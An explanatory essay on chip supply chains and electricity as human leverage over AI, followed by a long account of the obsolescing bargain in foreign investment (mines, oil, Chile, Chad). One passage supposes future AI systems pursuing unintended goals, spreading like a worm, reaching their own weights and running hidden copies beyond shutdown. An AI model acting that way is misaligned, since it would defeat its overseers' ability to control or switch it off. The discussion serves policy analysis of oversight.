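# Human control of chips and power as leverage over AI, and whether it lasts

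## What leverage do people have over AI through chips and electricity?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots and coding agents are computer programs that run on specialised chips. The chips sit in data centres, warehouse-like buildings that can draw as much power as a town. Companies in a handful of countries make the chips, the machines that print them and the memory that goes with them. People own and operate every part of this chain, so they can in principle refuse to supply chips and power, or switch off what they have already supplied. That gives them leverage, which is the ability to change what another party does by withholding something it needs or by penalising it.

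Policy researchers call the computing power that can be withheld "compute". A developer needs compute to train a model, which means adjusting billions of internal numbers (the model's weights) until it performs well, and to run the finished model for users. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and the rest to serve about a billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI is a research group that estimates how many AI chips exist and who holds them. Many of the figures below are its estimates, since the companies disclose little.

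### From chip design to the power line

The supply chain for AI chips starts with design. Epoch AI estimates that chips from Nvidia, an American company, provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and chips designed by Google and Amazon provide much of the rest. None of the three runs a chip factory. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how Google, for instance, designs the architecture of its Tensor Processing Unit, and the chip company Broadcom then does the physical design and orders the chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

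To make a chip, a factory (a "fab") coats a silicon disc with a layer of material and a light-sensitive film, projects a pattern onto the film (a step called lithography), and etches the pattern into the layer beneath. It repeats these steps for each further layer, and the whole process can take six months. Shorter wavelengths of light print smaller features, so fabs use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light for the most intricate layers of the most advanced chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines, according to its *Strategic report* for 2025, and it buys from 5,100 suppliers. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) puts the number of components in one machine at more than 100,000.

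China is trying to build its own EUV lithography machines. By October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex had shown a prototype of one component, the EUV light source. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, wrote that the prototype's reported performance fell far short of commercial needs and that experts doubted China could produce a viable machine within a decade. China also trails in older kinds of lithography, producing five machines a year compared with ASML's 130, according to James (2026) in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

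TSMC dominates the next stage, the fabs. It took 75% of the market for chips made to other companies' designs in the third quarter of 2026, against 6% for Samsung and 5% for China's SMIC, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026). TrendForce's figure for the previous quarter, 72.5%, was close to Counterpoint's, as reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Those shares cover chips of every kind. For the most advanced processors, *Compute is a Strategic Resource* (2025), an essay from the think tank IAPS, put TSMC's share at about 90%. Even so, Intel and Samsung both released chips of the newest generation, known as 2 nm, in early 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Samsung still has trouble getting enough working chips out of that process, which is one reason its share has been falling.

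An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers put in the same package as the processor so that data reaches it fast enough. Three firms make nearly all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix of South Korea had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, according to rounded figures in Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%, so shares can change quickly, though here they moved among the same three firms. China's CXMT grew from 4% to 10% of the wider memory market over that year but is not listed in the high-bandwidth figures.

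Finished chips go into data centres. By Epoch AI's count, the hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies together held just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and compute rented abroad, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

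Some of the best-known AI developers rent computing power from other companies. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, rents mainly from Google and Amazon. The top five developers were using roughly 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimates for the five add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. Google's quarter of the world total came to about 5 million, which puts the total at about 20 million. Epoch AI thinks the five developers' share may become much larger within a few years.

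The last source of leverage is electricity. The world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts at the start of 2026, about twice what New York City uses, according to an Epoch AI estimate in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). A data centre draws roughly double the rated power of its chips because of cooling and other overheads, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. No company has a position in electricity comparable to ASML's in chipmaking. Power is supplied locally, and local authorities can refuse it. In March 2024 Loudoun County in Virginia, home to the world's largest cluster of data centres, rejected a proposed data centre for the first time, partly because it would have needed 600 megawatts. American Affairs' *The Scramble for AI Computing Power*, which recounts the decision, also describes plans by Microsoft and Amazon to generate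 their own electricity.

### Why compute and not data or talent

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the case for using this chain as a policy tool. A government could also try to regulate the data, algorithms or skilled people that AI development needs, but the paper singles out compute because of four properties.

Compute is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in one place. The Microsoft site that the paper gives as typical of those used for GPT-4 probably had a capacity above 100 megawatts, and only about 140 data centres of that size existed in 2023. Compute is also excludable, since whoever possesses a chip decides who may send it instructions and can simply unplug it. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated,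 as described above.

The other inputs do worse on these tests. Once someone has published an algorithm, anyone can copy it for almost nothing. In the 1970s, the United States government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method. Talent is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit what a state may do to control it. A trained model is a file, so a thief can copy it.

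Developers keep learning to do more with less computing power, which is the usual objection to relying on chips for leverage. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek matched the performance of GPT-4, a model from 2023, at roughly a tenth of the training cost. IAPS replies that developers use such savings to build bigger models and serve more users, and that no leading company has ever had enough compute. That seems right about the race for the best model. It is less reassuring about any fixed level of danger, because a capability that needs a tenth of the computing power also fits into a data centre a tenth of the size, which is harder to find. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this, listing algorithmic progress and small, specialised, dangerous models among the limits of their approach.

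### Chokepoints and walk-away payoffs

Controlling a concentrated supply gives leverage only if the other side can't go elsewhere. A chokepoint is a stage of supply that others need and cannot soon replace, controlled by one party or by a few acting together. EUV lithography fits this definition about as well as anything in the world economy. High-bandwidth memory fits only if SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, or the governments over them, jointly refuse to supply it. Rented data-centre space fits less well still, since SpaceX, which built large data centres for its own AI, now rents capacity to Anthropic and even Google.

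Bargaining theory has a way to express this. A party's walk-away payoff, which theorists call the disagreement point, is what it gets if bargaining fails. On a common assumption the two sides split equally whatever they gain over their walk-away payoffs, so that each receives

own walk-away payoff + ½ × (total value of the deal − both walk-away payoffs).

Suppose a deal between an AI developer and a cloud company is worth 100. Without it, the developer would get 10, and the cloud company would get 40 by renting to someone else. The deal adds 50, and if they share that gain equally, the developer gets 35 and the cloud company gets 65. If the developer finds a second cloud company to rent from and its fallback rises to 40, each side gets 50, even though the first cloud company still owns the same chips. The split is also even if the developer's fallback stays at 10 but the cloud company's drops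 to 10, perhaps because it has no other customers. The owner of the chips can therefore lose leverage either because the other side needs the deal less or because the owner needs it more.

### Owning, having authority, being able to withhold

People who say humans "control" the chips may mean any of three things. One is ownership, which is often less clear than it looks. Outside investors may own part of a data centre through a joint venture, and lenders may hold it as collateral, while a technology company operates it and another company's models take up its capacity.

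A government can have legal authority over assets it has never owned, even assets in another country. In 2019 the United States pushed the Netherlands to block the sale to China of an EUV machine that neither government owned, and export controls have kept every such machine out of China since, as Low and colleagues recount.

Leverage also depends on the practical ability to withhold chips or power, which is different from the legal right to withhold them. American law restricted the sale of Nvidia's best chips to China, but smugglers still shipped over 100,000 of them there in 2024, by a very uncertain estimate that Epoch AI cites. A night-shift technician with access to the breakers can cut off a data centre without owning any of it or having the right to do so. Sastry and colleagues base the ability to exclude users on possession of the chips, and add that an owner can easily expel hackers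 once it has detected them. But an owner who does not know who is using the chips, or for what, has no reason to cut anyone off, even though it could.

### Two relations

Discussions of this leverage involve two relationships. One is between governments and AI companies. Governments can put pressure on a company because it has shareholders, staff and property, wants permits and customers, and can be fined by courts. Most of the measures Sastry and colleagues propose, such as chip registers and reporting by cloud providers, concern this relationship.

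In the other, people face AI systems that may pursue goals of their own. The same paper warns that future models might pursue unintended goals and spread through networks like a computer worm. It adds that the danger may be greater on the developer's own premises, where a model could more easily reach its own weights. Such a system owns nothing in law, so there is nothing to fine or confiscate. People would hold all the ownership and legal authority, but their leverage would depend on whether they could withhold chips and power in practice.

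Control over an AI company does not always bring control over its AI, and either can exist without the other. A government may lose its hold on a company that builds its next data centre abroad, while the company's engineers can still shut down every model they run. Or a company may obey a government's shutdown order, but copies of the system may still be running on machines that neither of them knows about. Control of the chip supply chain is also divided among parties in Veldhoven, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, and if one of them refuses to supply a customer, the customer may just buy from another.

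### New chips and installed chips

Leverage over AI hardware takes two forms: supply control, which is power over new chips and equipment, and site control, which is power over installed chips and the electricity they use. Different authorities often hold the two. For example, the Dutch government can block exports of ASML's EUV machines but cannot turn off a data centre in Virginia, where a county can refuse to let one be built. Site control also depends on where a data centre is, which may be outside its owner's country, since American hyperscalers commonly build abroad.

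Supply control and site control also work at different speeds. Supply control leaves existing equipment running, and that equipment lasts. About 95% of the lithography systems ASML has sold over the past 30 years are still in use, and AI chips probably last three to six years. But the stock of AI compute has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so at any moment about 70% of it is less than a year old. Halting supply would therefore stop growth quickly but take years to shrink the existing stock. Site control can act within minutes, and an emergency shutdown would rely on it.

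In late 2026 people have both kinds of leverage. No AI company can make its own EUV machines, and no AI system can keep a power station running without human help. But this leverage depends on what each side would get if it walked away and on what substitutes are available, and both can change even if ownership doesn't. Companies are now putting close to $1 trillion a year into AI infrastructure, much of it on assets they cannot move once built. Foreign investors in an earlier age often found that such spending turned a good bargain into a bad one, a pattern known as the obsolescing bargain.

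## Why did foreign firms lose bargaining power once their money was spent?

The economist Raymond Vernon described the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay*, a 1971 book about multinational companies. The idea applied first to mines and oilfields in developing countries. A foreign company would sign a contract on generous terms and build what it had promised, and some years later the government would ask for more.

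### How a good deal goes bad

A company choosing where to invest can usually go elsewhere, and it has money and skills that the host state (the government of the country where it invests) lacks. The state therefore offers good terms, such as low taxes, to attract the company. It does so in a concession, a contract that lets the firm extract a resource or run a service. Eden, Lenway and Schuler stress in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* that both sides expect to gain. The relative bargaining power of the firm and the state determines how they divide the gain.

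The company then builds the mine. Most of its money goes on things that are useless anywhere else, such as shafts, tunnels and a railway to the port. Before construction it could threaten to leave because it would have lost little, but leaving now would mean abandoning these assets, which Eden and colleagues compare to hostages.

Building the mine also shows whether the site has enough ore to be worth mining. If only one prospect in four does, a mining company needs each success to pay for three failures, so it insists on terms that will look very generous if the mine does well. Once the mine is running, people in the host country have little reason to think about the failures, and they see a foreign company sending large profits home. According to Eden and colleagues, the state becomes most dissatisfied with the deal when the investment turns out far more profitable than either side expected.

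Over the same years, local people learn the work. They staff the mine, then manage parts of it, and some start their own firms. The state needs the foreign company less because others could take its place, provided the country has all the skills and resources the business requires.

Eventually the state reopens the deal. It may raise taxes, demand a share of the ownership or seize the whole mine, which lawyers call expropriation. (The theory fits manufacturing much less well, since a manufacturer can keep bringing in technology that the state still wants.)

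### A mine in numbers

Suppose a mine costs 100 to build and yields 150. The two sides split equally whatever the deal adds to their walk-away payoffs, as in the earlier example of the AI developer and the cloud company.

| | Firm's walk-away payoff | State's walk-away payoff | Gain to split | Firm gets | State gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before building | 100 | 0 | 50 | 125 | 25 |
| After building | 20 | 0 | 130 | 85 | 65 |
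| After the state learns to run the mine | 20 | 90 | 40 | 40 | 110 |

Before it builds, the firm can walk away with its 100, and the state has nothing without the firm. A deal adds 50, which they split equally, so the firm ends up with 125 and the state with 25.

Once it has built the mine, the firm can recover only 20 of the 100 it spent, perhaps by removing its trucks. If the state then insists on bargaining again, the firm gets 85, so it loses 15 on a mine that makes a profit of 50. It stays because it would get only 20 by leaving.

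In the last row, the state has learned to run what remains of the mine by itself, though not very well, and could make 90 that way. It still prefers to keep the firm, because it then gets 110, but being able to take over improves the state's terms and reduces the firm's share to 40.

The firm lost bargaining power because its investment was sunk and because the state learned to run the mine. Under the equal split, the firm loses half of any fall in its own walk-away payoff and half of any rise in the state's. Sunk cost cut the firm's walk-away payoff by 80, which cost it 40. The state's new competence raised the state's walk-away payoff by 90, which cost the firm another 45. Sunk cost takes effect as soon as the firm spends the money, even if the state never learns anything. Competence builds up over years and is worth little until there is a mine to run. A state that could operate a mine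 but couldn't pay to build one would still have a walk-away payoff of zero in the first row. The difference matters for AI because money spent on a data centre is sunk from the start, even if only the operator can run it.

The equal split is assumed for convenience, and the firm's position gets worse without it. Before building, the firm won't accept less than 100 and the state won't let it have more than 150, so they will settle somewhere in between. After building, the firm would stay for anything above 20. Once the state can make 90 alone, it has no reason to leave the firm more than 60, so the firm can't get its 100 back however well it negotiates.

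### The hold-up problem

A firm that foresees all this doesn't build. It keeps its 100 and the state gets nothing, although the mine would have left the two of them with 50 more in total. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A firm that expects to end up in the second row breaks even on a mine costing 100 only if the mine yields at least 180, so it won't build mines that would yield between 100 and 180, even though they are worth building.

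The problem also arises outside foreign investment. Thomas and Worrall (1990), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, connect it to earlier work on ordinary companies. Grout showed in 1984 that shareholders invest too little if workers can bargain over the proceeds once the machines are in place. Klein, Crawford and Alchian had suggested in 1978 that a buyer and a seller in this position might merge so that neither could exploit the other, but a mining company cannot merge with a sovereign state.

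The state could instead pay in advance. If it gave the firm 40 before construction, and they later split the proceeds 85 to the firm and 65 to the state, the firm would end up with 125 and the state with 25, as they first agreed. But a state that has invited a foreign firm in for its capital may not have 40 to spare. Such payments are very rare in oil and gas, according to *The Geoeconomics of Contract Enforcement* (Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez, 2026).

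Courts offer limited help. Thomas and Worrall point out that a state has a well-established legal right to expropriate foreign property on its own territory. An international centre can arbitrate such disputes, but in the end it can't extract more compensation than the state is willing to pay. (Treaties that give investors a right to arbitration have become much more common since they wrote.)

Pressure from the investor's own government can backfire, because the threat of a penalty stops deterring once there is nothing left to withhold. After Sri Lanka took over some American companies' petrol distribution facilities, the United States suspended aid in 1963. The Sri Lankan government then nationalised nearly all the other petroleum marketing facilities, since it had no more aid to lose.

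### Deals that hold without a court

Companies nevertheless invested large sums abroad, so many of them must have expected to get their money back. Thomas and Worrall's explanation is that a state that seizes this year's output loses next year's investment. If the future is valuable enough, the deal is self-enforcing, meaning each side keeps to it only because it expects to gain more that way than by breaking it.

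Their model works as follows. Each year the firm decides how much to invest. The investment produces some output, and the state then decides whether to take its agreed payment or to confiscate everything. In the basic version the capital wears out by the end of the year. The state can produce nothing without the firm, and if it breaks the agreement the firm never invests there again. The state therefore keeps the deal as long as

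agreed payment this year + present value of all later payments ≥ this year's whole output.

This only works if the relationship has no known last year. In a known last year, the state would have no future payments to protect, so it would confiscate everything. The firm would foresee that and invest nothing that year. The state would then have no reason to refrain from confiscation the year before, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier year.

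Investing more produces more output, which gives the state more to confiscate. The firm can make confiscation less tempting by investing less or by promising the state more. Its most profitable plan is to start with small investments and no payments, then make larger payments later. A state that cares only about the present value of its income doesn't mind the delay. As the payments get closer, they are worth more to the state, so the firm can safely invest more.

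Paltseva and colleagues use a simple version of this model in which revenue grows with the square root of investment, and they illustrate it for a case where money a year from now is worth 80% of money today. Scale their example so that the ideal investment is 100 a year, which brings in 200 and leaves a profit of 100. If no outside party enforces the contract and the firm can choose the terms at the outset, its best plan looks like this:

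| Year | Investment | Revenue | Payment to the state | Value of the deal to the state | Value of the deal to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 105 | 0 | 105 | 361 |
| 2 | 43 | 131 | 0 | 131 | 354 |
| 3 | 67 | 164 | 0 | 164 | 333 |
| 4 onwards | 100 | 200 | 41 | 205 | 295 |

The last two columns give the present value, in that year, of everything each side will get from then on. In the first three years, the deal is worth exactly as much to the state as the revenue it could confiscate, which is just enough to deter confiscation. From year four, the firm could also schedule the payments differently; 41 a year is the version with equal payments. Investment more than triples, but the firm's expected future return falls from 361 to 295.

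The firm could invest 100 from the start if it promised the state 40 every year. Its own return would then be worth only 300, so it prefers to begin small. If a court could enforce the contract, the firm would invest 100 at once, pay the state nothing and make 500. So in this model the state does better because no court can enforce its promises. It gets a deal worth 105 instead of nothing, while the two sides together get 466 instead of 500. These results depend heavily on the assumption that the firm dictates the opening terms.

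Thomas and Worrall present the firm's declining return as an extension of Vernon's idea, but its cause is different. In the basic version of their model, no capital lasts beyond a year and the state never learns to run anything, so neither of the forces in the mine example can build up. The return falls because the firm planned to take its profits early and leave the state's for later. A tax holiday, in which a new investor pays no tax for its first few years, follows the same pattern. A company's shrinking share in the historical record therefore doesn't by itself prove that the state outmanoeuvred it.

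Some of the assumptions matter less than they seem to. When Thomas and Worrall let capital last for many years, it still builds up gradually. If the state could run the project alone, though less efficiently, confiscation would be more tempting and the firm would have to offer the state more, but the overall pattern would stay the same.

The threat never to return is harder to defend. After a seizure both sides would gain by starting again, so the state might not believe that the firm would stay away. Thomas and Worrall therefore assume that the two do start again, on the worst terms for the state that the firm would offer. Investment still starts low and rises, but the state has to be more patient. In their example, investment can reach the ideal level only if next year's money is worth at least 71% of this year's, compared with 50% when the firm would stay away for good.

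Companies sometimes invest in this gradual way. Imperial Oil cancelled a tar sands project in Canada in 1981 and later resumed it in six stages. An executive explained, "We want to make sure the incentives are still there."

Paltseva and colleagues provide a much broader test, using 7,450 oil and gas fields that began producing between 1960 and 1999. For much of the twentieth century, the American, British and French armed forces gave their countries' oil companies some protection abroad. Around 1967, those governments cut their foreign military interventions from about 2.4 a year to one. If the model is right, their companies should then have started developing new fields more slowly, but only in countries where institutions were too weak to protect a contract.

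The paper measures slowness as the time a field took to produce 66% of its first 35 years' output. For American, British and French companies in countries with weak institutions, that time grew by two to four years, which brought them into line with companies from other rich countries. The other companies faced the same oil prices and host governments, so neither can easily account for the change. This is good evidence that outside enforcement affects how fast firms invest. But the data cover what firms produced and paid, not what they had promised, so the promises central to the theory remain an inference.

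Host governments' share of the profits also rose by about 20 percentage points. This fits the model less closely, because weaker enforcement should increase the deal's total value to the state but could raise or lower the state's share in any particular year.

### Why states seize what they could tax

In Thomas and Worrall's model, the firm always offers just enough to prevent a seizure, so none occurs. In reality, states seized foreign companies many times, often at a cost to themselves. *Determinants of Expropriation in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Sonin and Kolotilin, 2007) explains this with a model in which the government can't make a binding promise not to seize the company, nor the company one to pay high taxes.

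In an article for VoxEU, they ask why a government would ever take over oilfields from a multinational company. These companies generally produce oil more efficiently than governments do, so when the oil price jumps, a government should do better by leaving the company in place and taxing the windfall.

Bargaining power depended on who had the money at each point. Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2008) lay out the order of events in *Цены на нефть и риск национализации* ("Oil prices and the risk of nationalisation"), a Russian-language account of the same work. Each year begins with a new oil price. The state then decides whether to seize the company. If it doesn't, the company sells its oil and decides whether to pay its taxes and how much to invest for the following year. A company that refuses to pay its taxes loses the business but keeps the cash from that year's sales.

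Suppose oil that normally sells for 100 sells for 300 this year. The state would like most of the extra 200, but the company will pay no more than it expects to gain by staying in the country. That expected gain is no higher than usual, because in the model a high price this year doesn't make a high price next year more likely. If the state demands more than that, the company can keep its 300 and leave. The most the state can collect in tax is therefore the same in a boom as in an ordinary year, while the value of the oil it can seize has tripled.

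Seizing the company has two costs for the state. It pays a one-off price, C, in the form of court battles, broken treaties and sanctions. It also becomes a less efficient producer, needing γ times as much capital as the company for the same output. If output grows with the square root of capital, a deal with no seizures and the ideal level of investment is possible only when

highest possible price ÷ average price ≤ C ÷ average year's revenue + δ ÷ (2(1 − δ)) × (1 − 1/γ),

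where δ is the value today of 1 received next year. Take a δ of 0.9 and a C equal to half an average year's revenue. If the state needs twice as much capital as the company, the deal can survive a price of up to 2.75 times the average. If the state improves until it needs only one and a half times as much, the limit falls to 2.

When prices can go above the limit, the company invests less because it knows it may lose everything in a boom. The state leaves it alone at ordinary prices and seizes it at very high ones. Both would be better off if the company could commit in advance to handing over the windfall, because the state could then collect the money without taking over an industry it runs badly. This problem doesn't arise in Thomas and Worrall's model, where the state can take its payment directly from the year's output.

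Guriev and colleagues also assume that no private company will deal with a country again after a seizure. They acknowledge that this is too strict. Nigeria, for example, seized BP's assets in the 1970s and promptly auctioned them off. If investors come back that quickly, a state risks less by seizing a company than the model implies, and a smaller jump in the oil price could lead it to do so.

In Guriev and colleagues' account, a more skilled population could either raise or lower the risk of seizure, whereas in the mine example anything the state learned made the firm worse off. A state that can run an oilfield well has more to gain from seizing one. But an educated population also makes for better tax collectors, and a state that can collect what a company owes has less need to take the company over.

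## Where did bargaining power move to the host state?

The clearest sign that a host state has gained bargaining power over a foreign company is that it takes the company's property. The political scientist Stephen Kobrin counted how often developing countries did this from 1960 to 1979, and other researchers later extended the count to 2006. Kobrin counted acts rather than companies, so a government that took over ten foreign banks in one year added one act to the count, the same as if it had taken over the only foreign bank in the country.

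Seizures were most common in the 1970s. In *The Demise of Expropriation as an Instrument of LDC Policy 1980-1992*, a study of less developed countries (LDCs), Minor (1994) found that seizures kept declining through the 1980s and saw little prospect of a return. Many developing countries had begun to protect foreign investors by then, and governments selling state-owned companies seemed unlikely to want new ones. But seizures became more frequent again from the mid-1990s, though they were less common than in the 1970s.

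Mining and oil companies were at greater risk of seizure than others, as Vernon's theory predicts for assets that nobody can move. The timing of seizures also tracked mineral prices. In the later years of the count, the countries that seized companies had a larger share of their foreign investment in natural resources than the countries that didn't. We would expect the opposite if investors had been avoiding the danger. Perhaps investors hoped to earn enough before a seizure came, or perhaps a country with many foreign mines has more to seize.

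### What the counts leave out

A state can get more out of a foreign company without seizing it, and a count of seizures misses these cases. *Project Financing & Political Risk Mitigation* (Arbogast, 2009) describes one from Malaysia. In 1978 Exxon, where Arbogast later worked as a finance executive, borrowed money to develop oilfields there. The lenders included three of the largest American banks and the three largest Malaysian ones. Exxon guaranteed them against every risk except a change in the tax terms, hoping that Malaysia would leave the taxes alone to avoid hurting banks it relied on.

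Malaysia demanded more money through new taxes even though oil prices soared in 1979 and 1980. The banks sent senior executives to talk to the government, found that the taxes would still leave enough to repay their loans, and dropped the matter. Exxon paid the higher taxes and kept the oilfields, so a count of expropriations would not include this case.

Other cases look like ordinary sales. In December 2006 Shell had to sell just over half of Sakhalin-2, a Russian oil project, to the state-controlled gas company Gazprom, after an environmental agency threatened its licence. Guriev and colleagues mention this in their VoxEU article, along with similar concessions by oil companies in Venezuela, Bolivia and Ecuador. Whether researchers count such a deal as a seizure depends on how much pressure they think the state applied.

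The low number of expropriations in the 1980s is also ambiguous evidence that foreign companies had regained their bargaining power. According to Arbogast, nationalisation ended the international oil companies' concessions in the three years after the Arab oil embargo of 1973. Governments that already owned their oilfields had few left to seize.

### High prices and weak institutions

The best statistical evidence on timing comes from the oil industry. In *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011) tested their theory that states seize oil companies during price booms, using worldwide data from 1960 to 2006. An earlier version, with data ending in 2002, included 73 nationalisations. They chose oil partly because seizures of oil companies are hard to miss, and partly because oil has a world price with a long record.

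They extended Kobrin's list and asked whether seizures were more likely when the oil price was above its long-run trend, and when a country had weak political institutions. They measured institutions in two ways, by how tightly other bodies constrained the head of government and by how democratic the country was. Both high prices and weak institutions made seizures more likely. The result held when they compared each country only with itself at other times, so permanent differences between countries such as Norway and Libya can't account for it.

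However, a world price rises for every producer at once, so the study's 73 seizures amount to fewer than 73 independent tests of the price effect. Most of them happened in the 1970s, when governments could also see their neighbours nationalising and getting away with it. The later record helps separate the two influences, because seizures almost disappeared when the price fell in the 1980s and 1990s and came back when it recovered in the 2000s, long after the politics of the 1970s had passed.

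This is hard to explain by sunk cost alone. An oil company's wells and pipelines were as immovable in 1990 as in 1975. If that were enough to cause a seizure, the danger would start when construction ended and continue whatever the oil price. Sunk cost makes a company vulnerable, but whether and when the state seizes its assets also depends heavily on how much they are worth and how freely the state's rulers can act.

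Political unrest seems to matter much less than weak institutions. David Jodice's 1980 study of fifty developing countries found that internal war made expropriation more likely. In *Reassessing the link between political stability and expropriation propensity*, Minor repeated the analysis with the published data and found that internal war explained at most 6.5% of the variation between countries. In 35 of the fifty countries, political violence was lower from 1968 to 1976, the years of the seizures, than in the decade before. Zambia's takeover of its copper mines began calmly in August 1969, when President Kenneth Kaunda invited the foreign owners to sell the state 51%. Some of the owners' officials had discussed a hypothetical scheme of this kind at an economics club eight months earlier.

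Jodice's strongest predictor of expropriation was unstable export earnings, and other researchers have confirmed this. Minor takes this to mean that economic failure leads to both unrest and expropriation. But booms also make export earnings unstable, and states seized oil companies during booms. Between 1971 and 2006, countries in a financial crisis expropriated less. Governments seem more likely to have seized companies when there was a lot to gain than when they were desperate.

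### Kennecott and Anaconda in Chile

Two American companies, Anaconda and Kennecott, ran Chile's largest copper mines in the 1960s. In a 1974 book about them, the political scientist Theodore Moran found that they prepared for nationalisation very differently.

Kennecott sold 51% of its El Teniente mine to the Chilean state and lent the proceeds back to pay for an expansion. The Chilean state guaranteed the loan, and the United States government insured it. Kennecott borrowed more from the Export-Import Bank, an American government lender. It also sold future copper to customers in Europe and Asia, and raised money by selling banks the right to collect those customers' payments. A Chilean government that seized the mine and refused to pay would therefore be in dispute with creditors and customers on three continents. Anaconda kept full ownership for as long as it could, paid for expansion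 with its own money, and had no comparable network of creditors and customers.

In 1971 President Salvador Allende's government nationalised Kennecott's and Anaconda's copper mines in Chile and deducted past "excess profits" from the compensation. Kennecott recovered nearly full compensation through its guarantees and insurance, while Anaconda got none from Allende. The military government that overthrew him later settled with both companies. Since the two firms faced the same government in the same industry and year, Kennecott's preparations probably explain much of the difference, though two companies are a small sample. Kennecott's allies put enough pressure on the government to get the company's money back, but they could not stop it from taking the mine.

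### The World Bank in Chad

In Chad, the World Bank lost its leverage as a lender. Governments own the Bank, and its main purpose is to reduce poverty. Conoco found oil in southern Chad in the 1970s, but the country is landlocked and was at war for much of the next two decades. Exporting the oil would require a 1,070-kilometre pipeline through Cameroon to the Atlantic. Exxon, which led the group of companies with rights to the oil, worried that either government might change the terms once the money was spent. The commercial banks had been little help in Malaysia, so Exxon wanted a lender that neither government would dare to offend.

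Companies and commercial banks put up more than 90% of the money for the Chad oil project, but Exxon said it would not proceed without the World Bank. This made the Bank a gatekeeper, according to *Petroleum blues* (Gould and Winters, 2012). The Bank used this position to set conditions on how Chad would spend its oil income.

Chad's parliament wrote the conditions into law in January 1999. The companies would pay Chad's royalties and dividends into an account at Citibank in London, which the World Bank could freeze. After debt payments, 10% would go into a fund for future generations. Of the rest, 80% would go to priorities such as health and education, 5% to the region that produced the oil, and 15% to the government to spend as it liked. A nine-member committee, the Collège, would check the spending. Four of its members came from outside the government, including one from the trade unions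 and one from religious groups. The scheme did not cover taxes on the oil companies.

*An Obsolescing Bargain in Chad* (Gould and Winters, 2007) applies Vernon's idea to what happened next. It uses a model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein in which two sides take turns making offers and the side that loses less by waiting gets more. At the start, Chad could not get its oil to market without the Bank's approval. By 2008, the Bank had lost nearly every means of pressure it started with.

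#### The power to stop the project

The Bank's board approved the project in June 2000, and oil began to flow in July 2003, a year ahead of schedule. From then on, the Bank could no longer threaten to block the pipeline's construction. Its approval was like a mining company's sunk investment, because it was valuable to Chad before it was given and the Bank couldn't take it back.

The conditions that applied during construction worked better than the later ones. *The World Bank Group Program of Support for the Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development* (World Bank Independent Evaluation Group, 2009) rated the handling of environmental and social effects as satisfactory before and during construction, but found that social problems emerged afterwards. The companies handled much of this work and may have been more willing than the government to keep their promises, but we would also expect this pattern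 if the Bank's leverage came mainly from its ability to hold up the project.

It is unclear how much the Bank could have achieved by refusing. Arbogast thinks the financing would have failed without the Bank. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group considers it virtually certain that someone would have built the pipeline anyway, perhaps a year or two later, because oil prices rose so much after 2000. Both could be right, since nobody in 1999 could count on that rise.

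#### Loans that Chad no longer needed

The Bank had also linked its future lending to whether Chad followed the rules. This was a serious threat to a government with an income of about $112 million in 2000. But the planners had assumed that oil would stay cheap. Arbogast compares the prices in the project's financial plan with the average price of American crude oil, in dollars per barrel:

| | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 |
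|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price in the plan | 14.29 | 14.64 | 14.78 | 14.94 |
| Actual price of American crude | 37.66 | 50.04 | 58.30 | 64.20 |

Chad's oil is of lower quality and sold for less, but by 2008 the government's income still exceeded $2 billion, almost 90% of it from oil. Oil brought in far more than all foreign aid combined, and the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group judged that this sharply changed the balance of leverage. The Bank could still cut off its loans, but losing them would hurt Chad much less than before.

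The windfall also gave President Idriss Déby a grievance. Chad had too few engineers, planners and contractors to spend the money on schools and clinics as fast as it arrived, so it piled up in accounts the government could not freely use. The Bank had planned to improve Chad's ability to manage the money while the companies built the pipeline, but the companies finished first.

#### The committee

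Déby gained influence over the Collège before much oil money had arrived. Parliament chose two of the Collège's members, and Déby's supporters held 72% of its seats after opposition parties boycotted the 2002 election. The central bank and the supreme court each supplied one more member. Déby then put a brother-in-law in charge of the bank and replaced the head of the court. The Collège still published a report in 2004 criticizing overpriced goods and a lack of competitive bidding, but the Collège had no legal power to make the government act. In 2007 the government replaced three of the members from outside the state with more compliant people, according to the International Crisis Group's *Oil in Chad* (2010).

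#### The frozen account

The London account was the Bank's most direct leverage over Chad. By late 2005 Déby was facing army desertions, a strike by unpaid civil servants and rebels based in Sudan. On 29 December Chad changed the law without the Bank's consent. It abolished the fund for future generations, increased the share the government could spend freely and added security to the list of priorities. A week later the Bank suspended its lending to Chad and froze the account.

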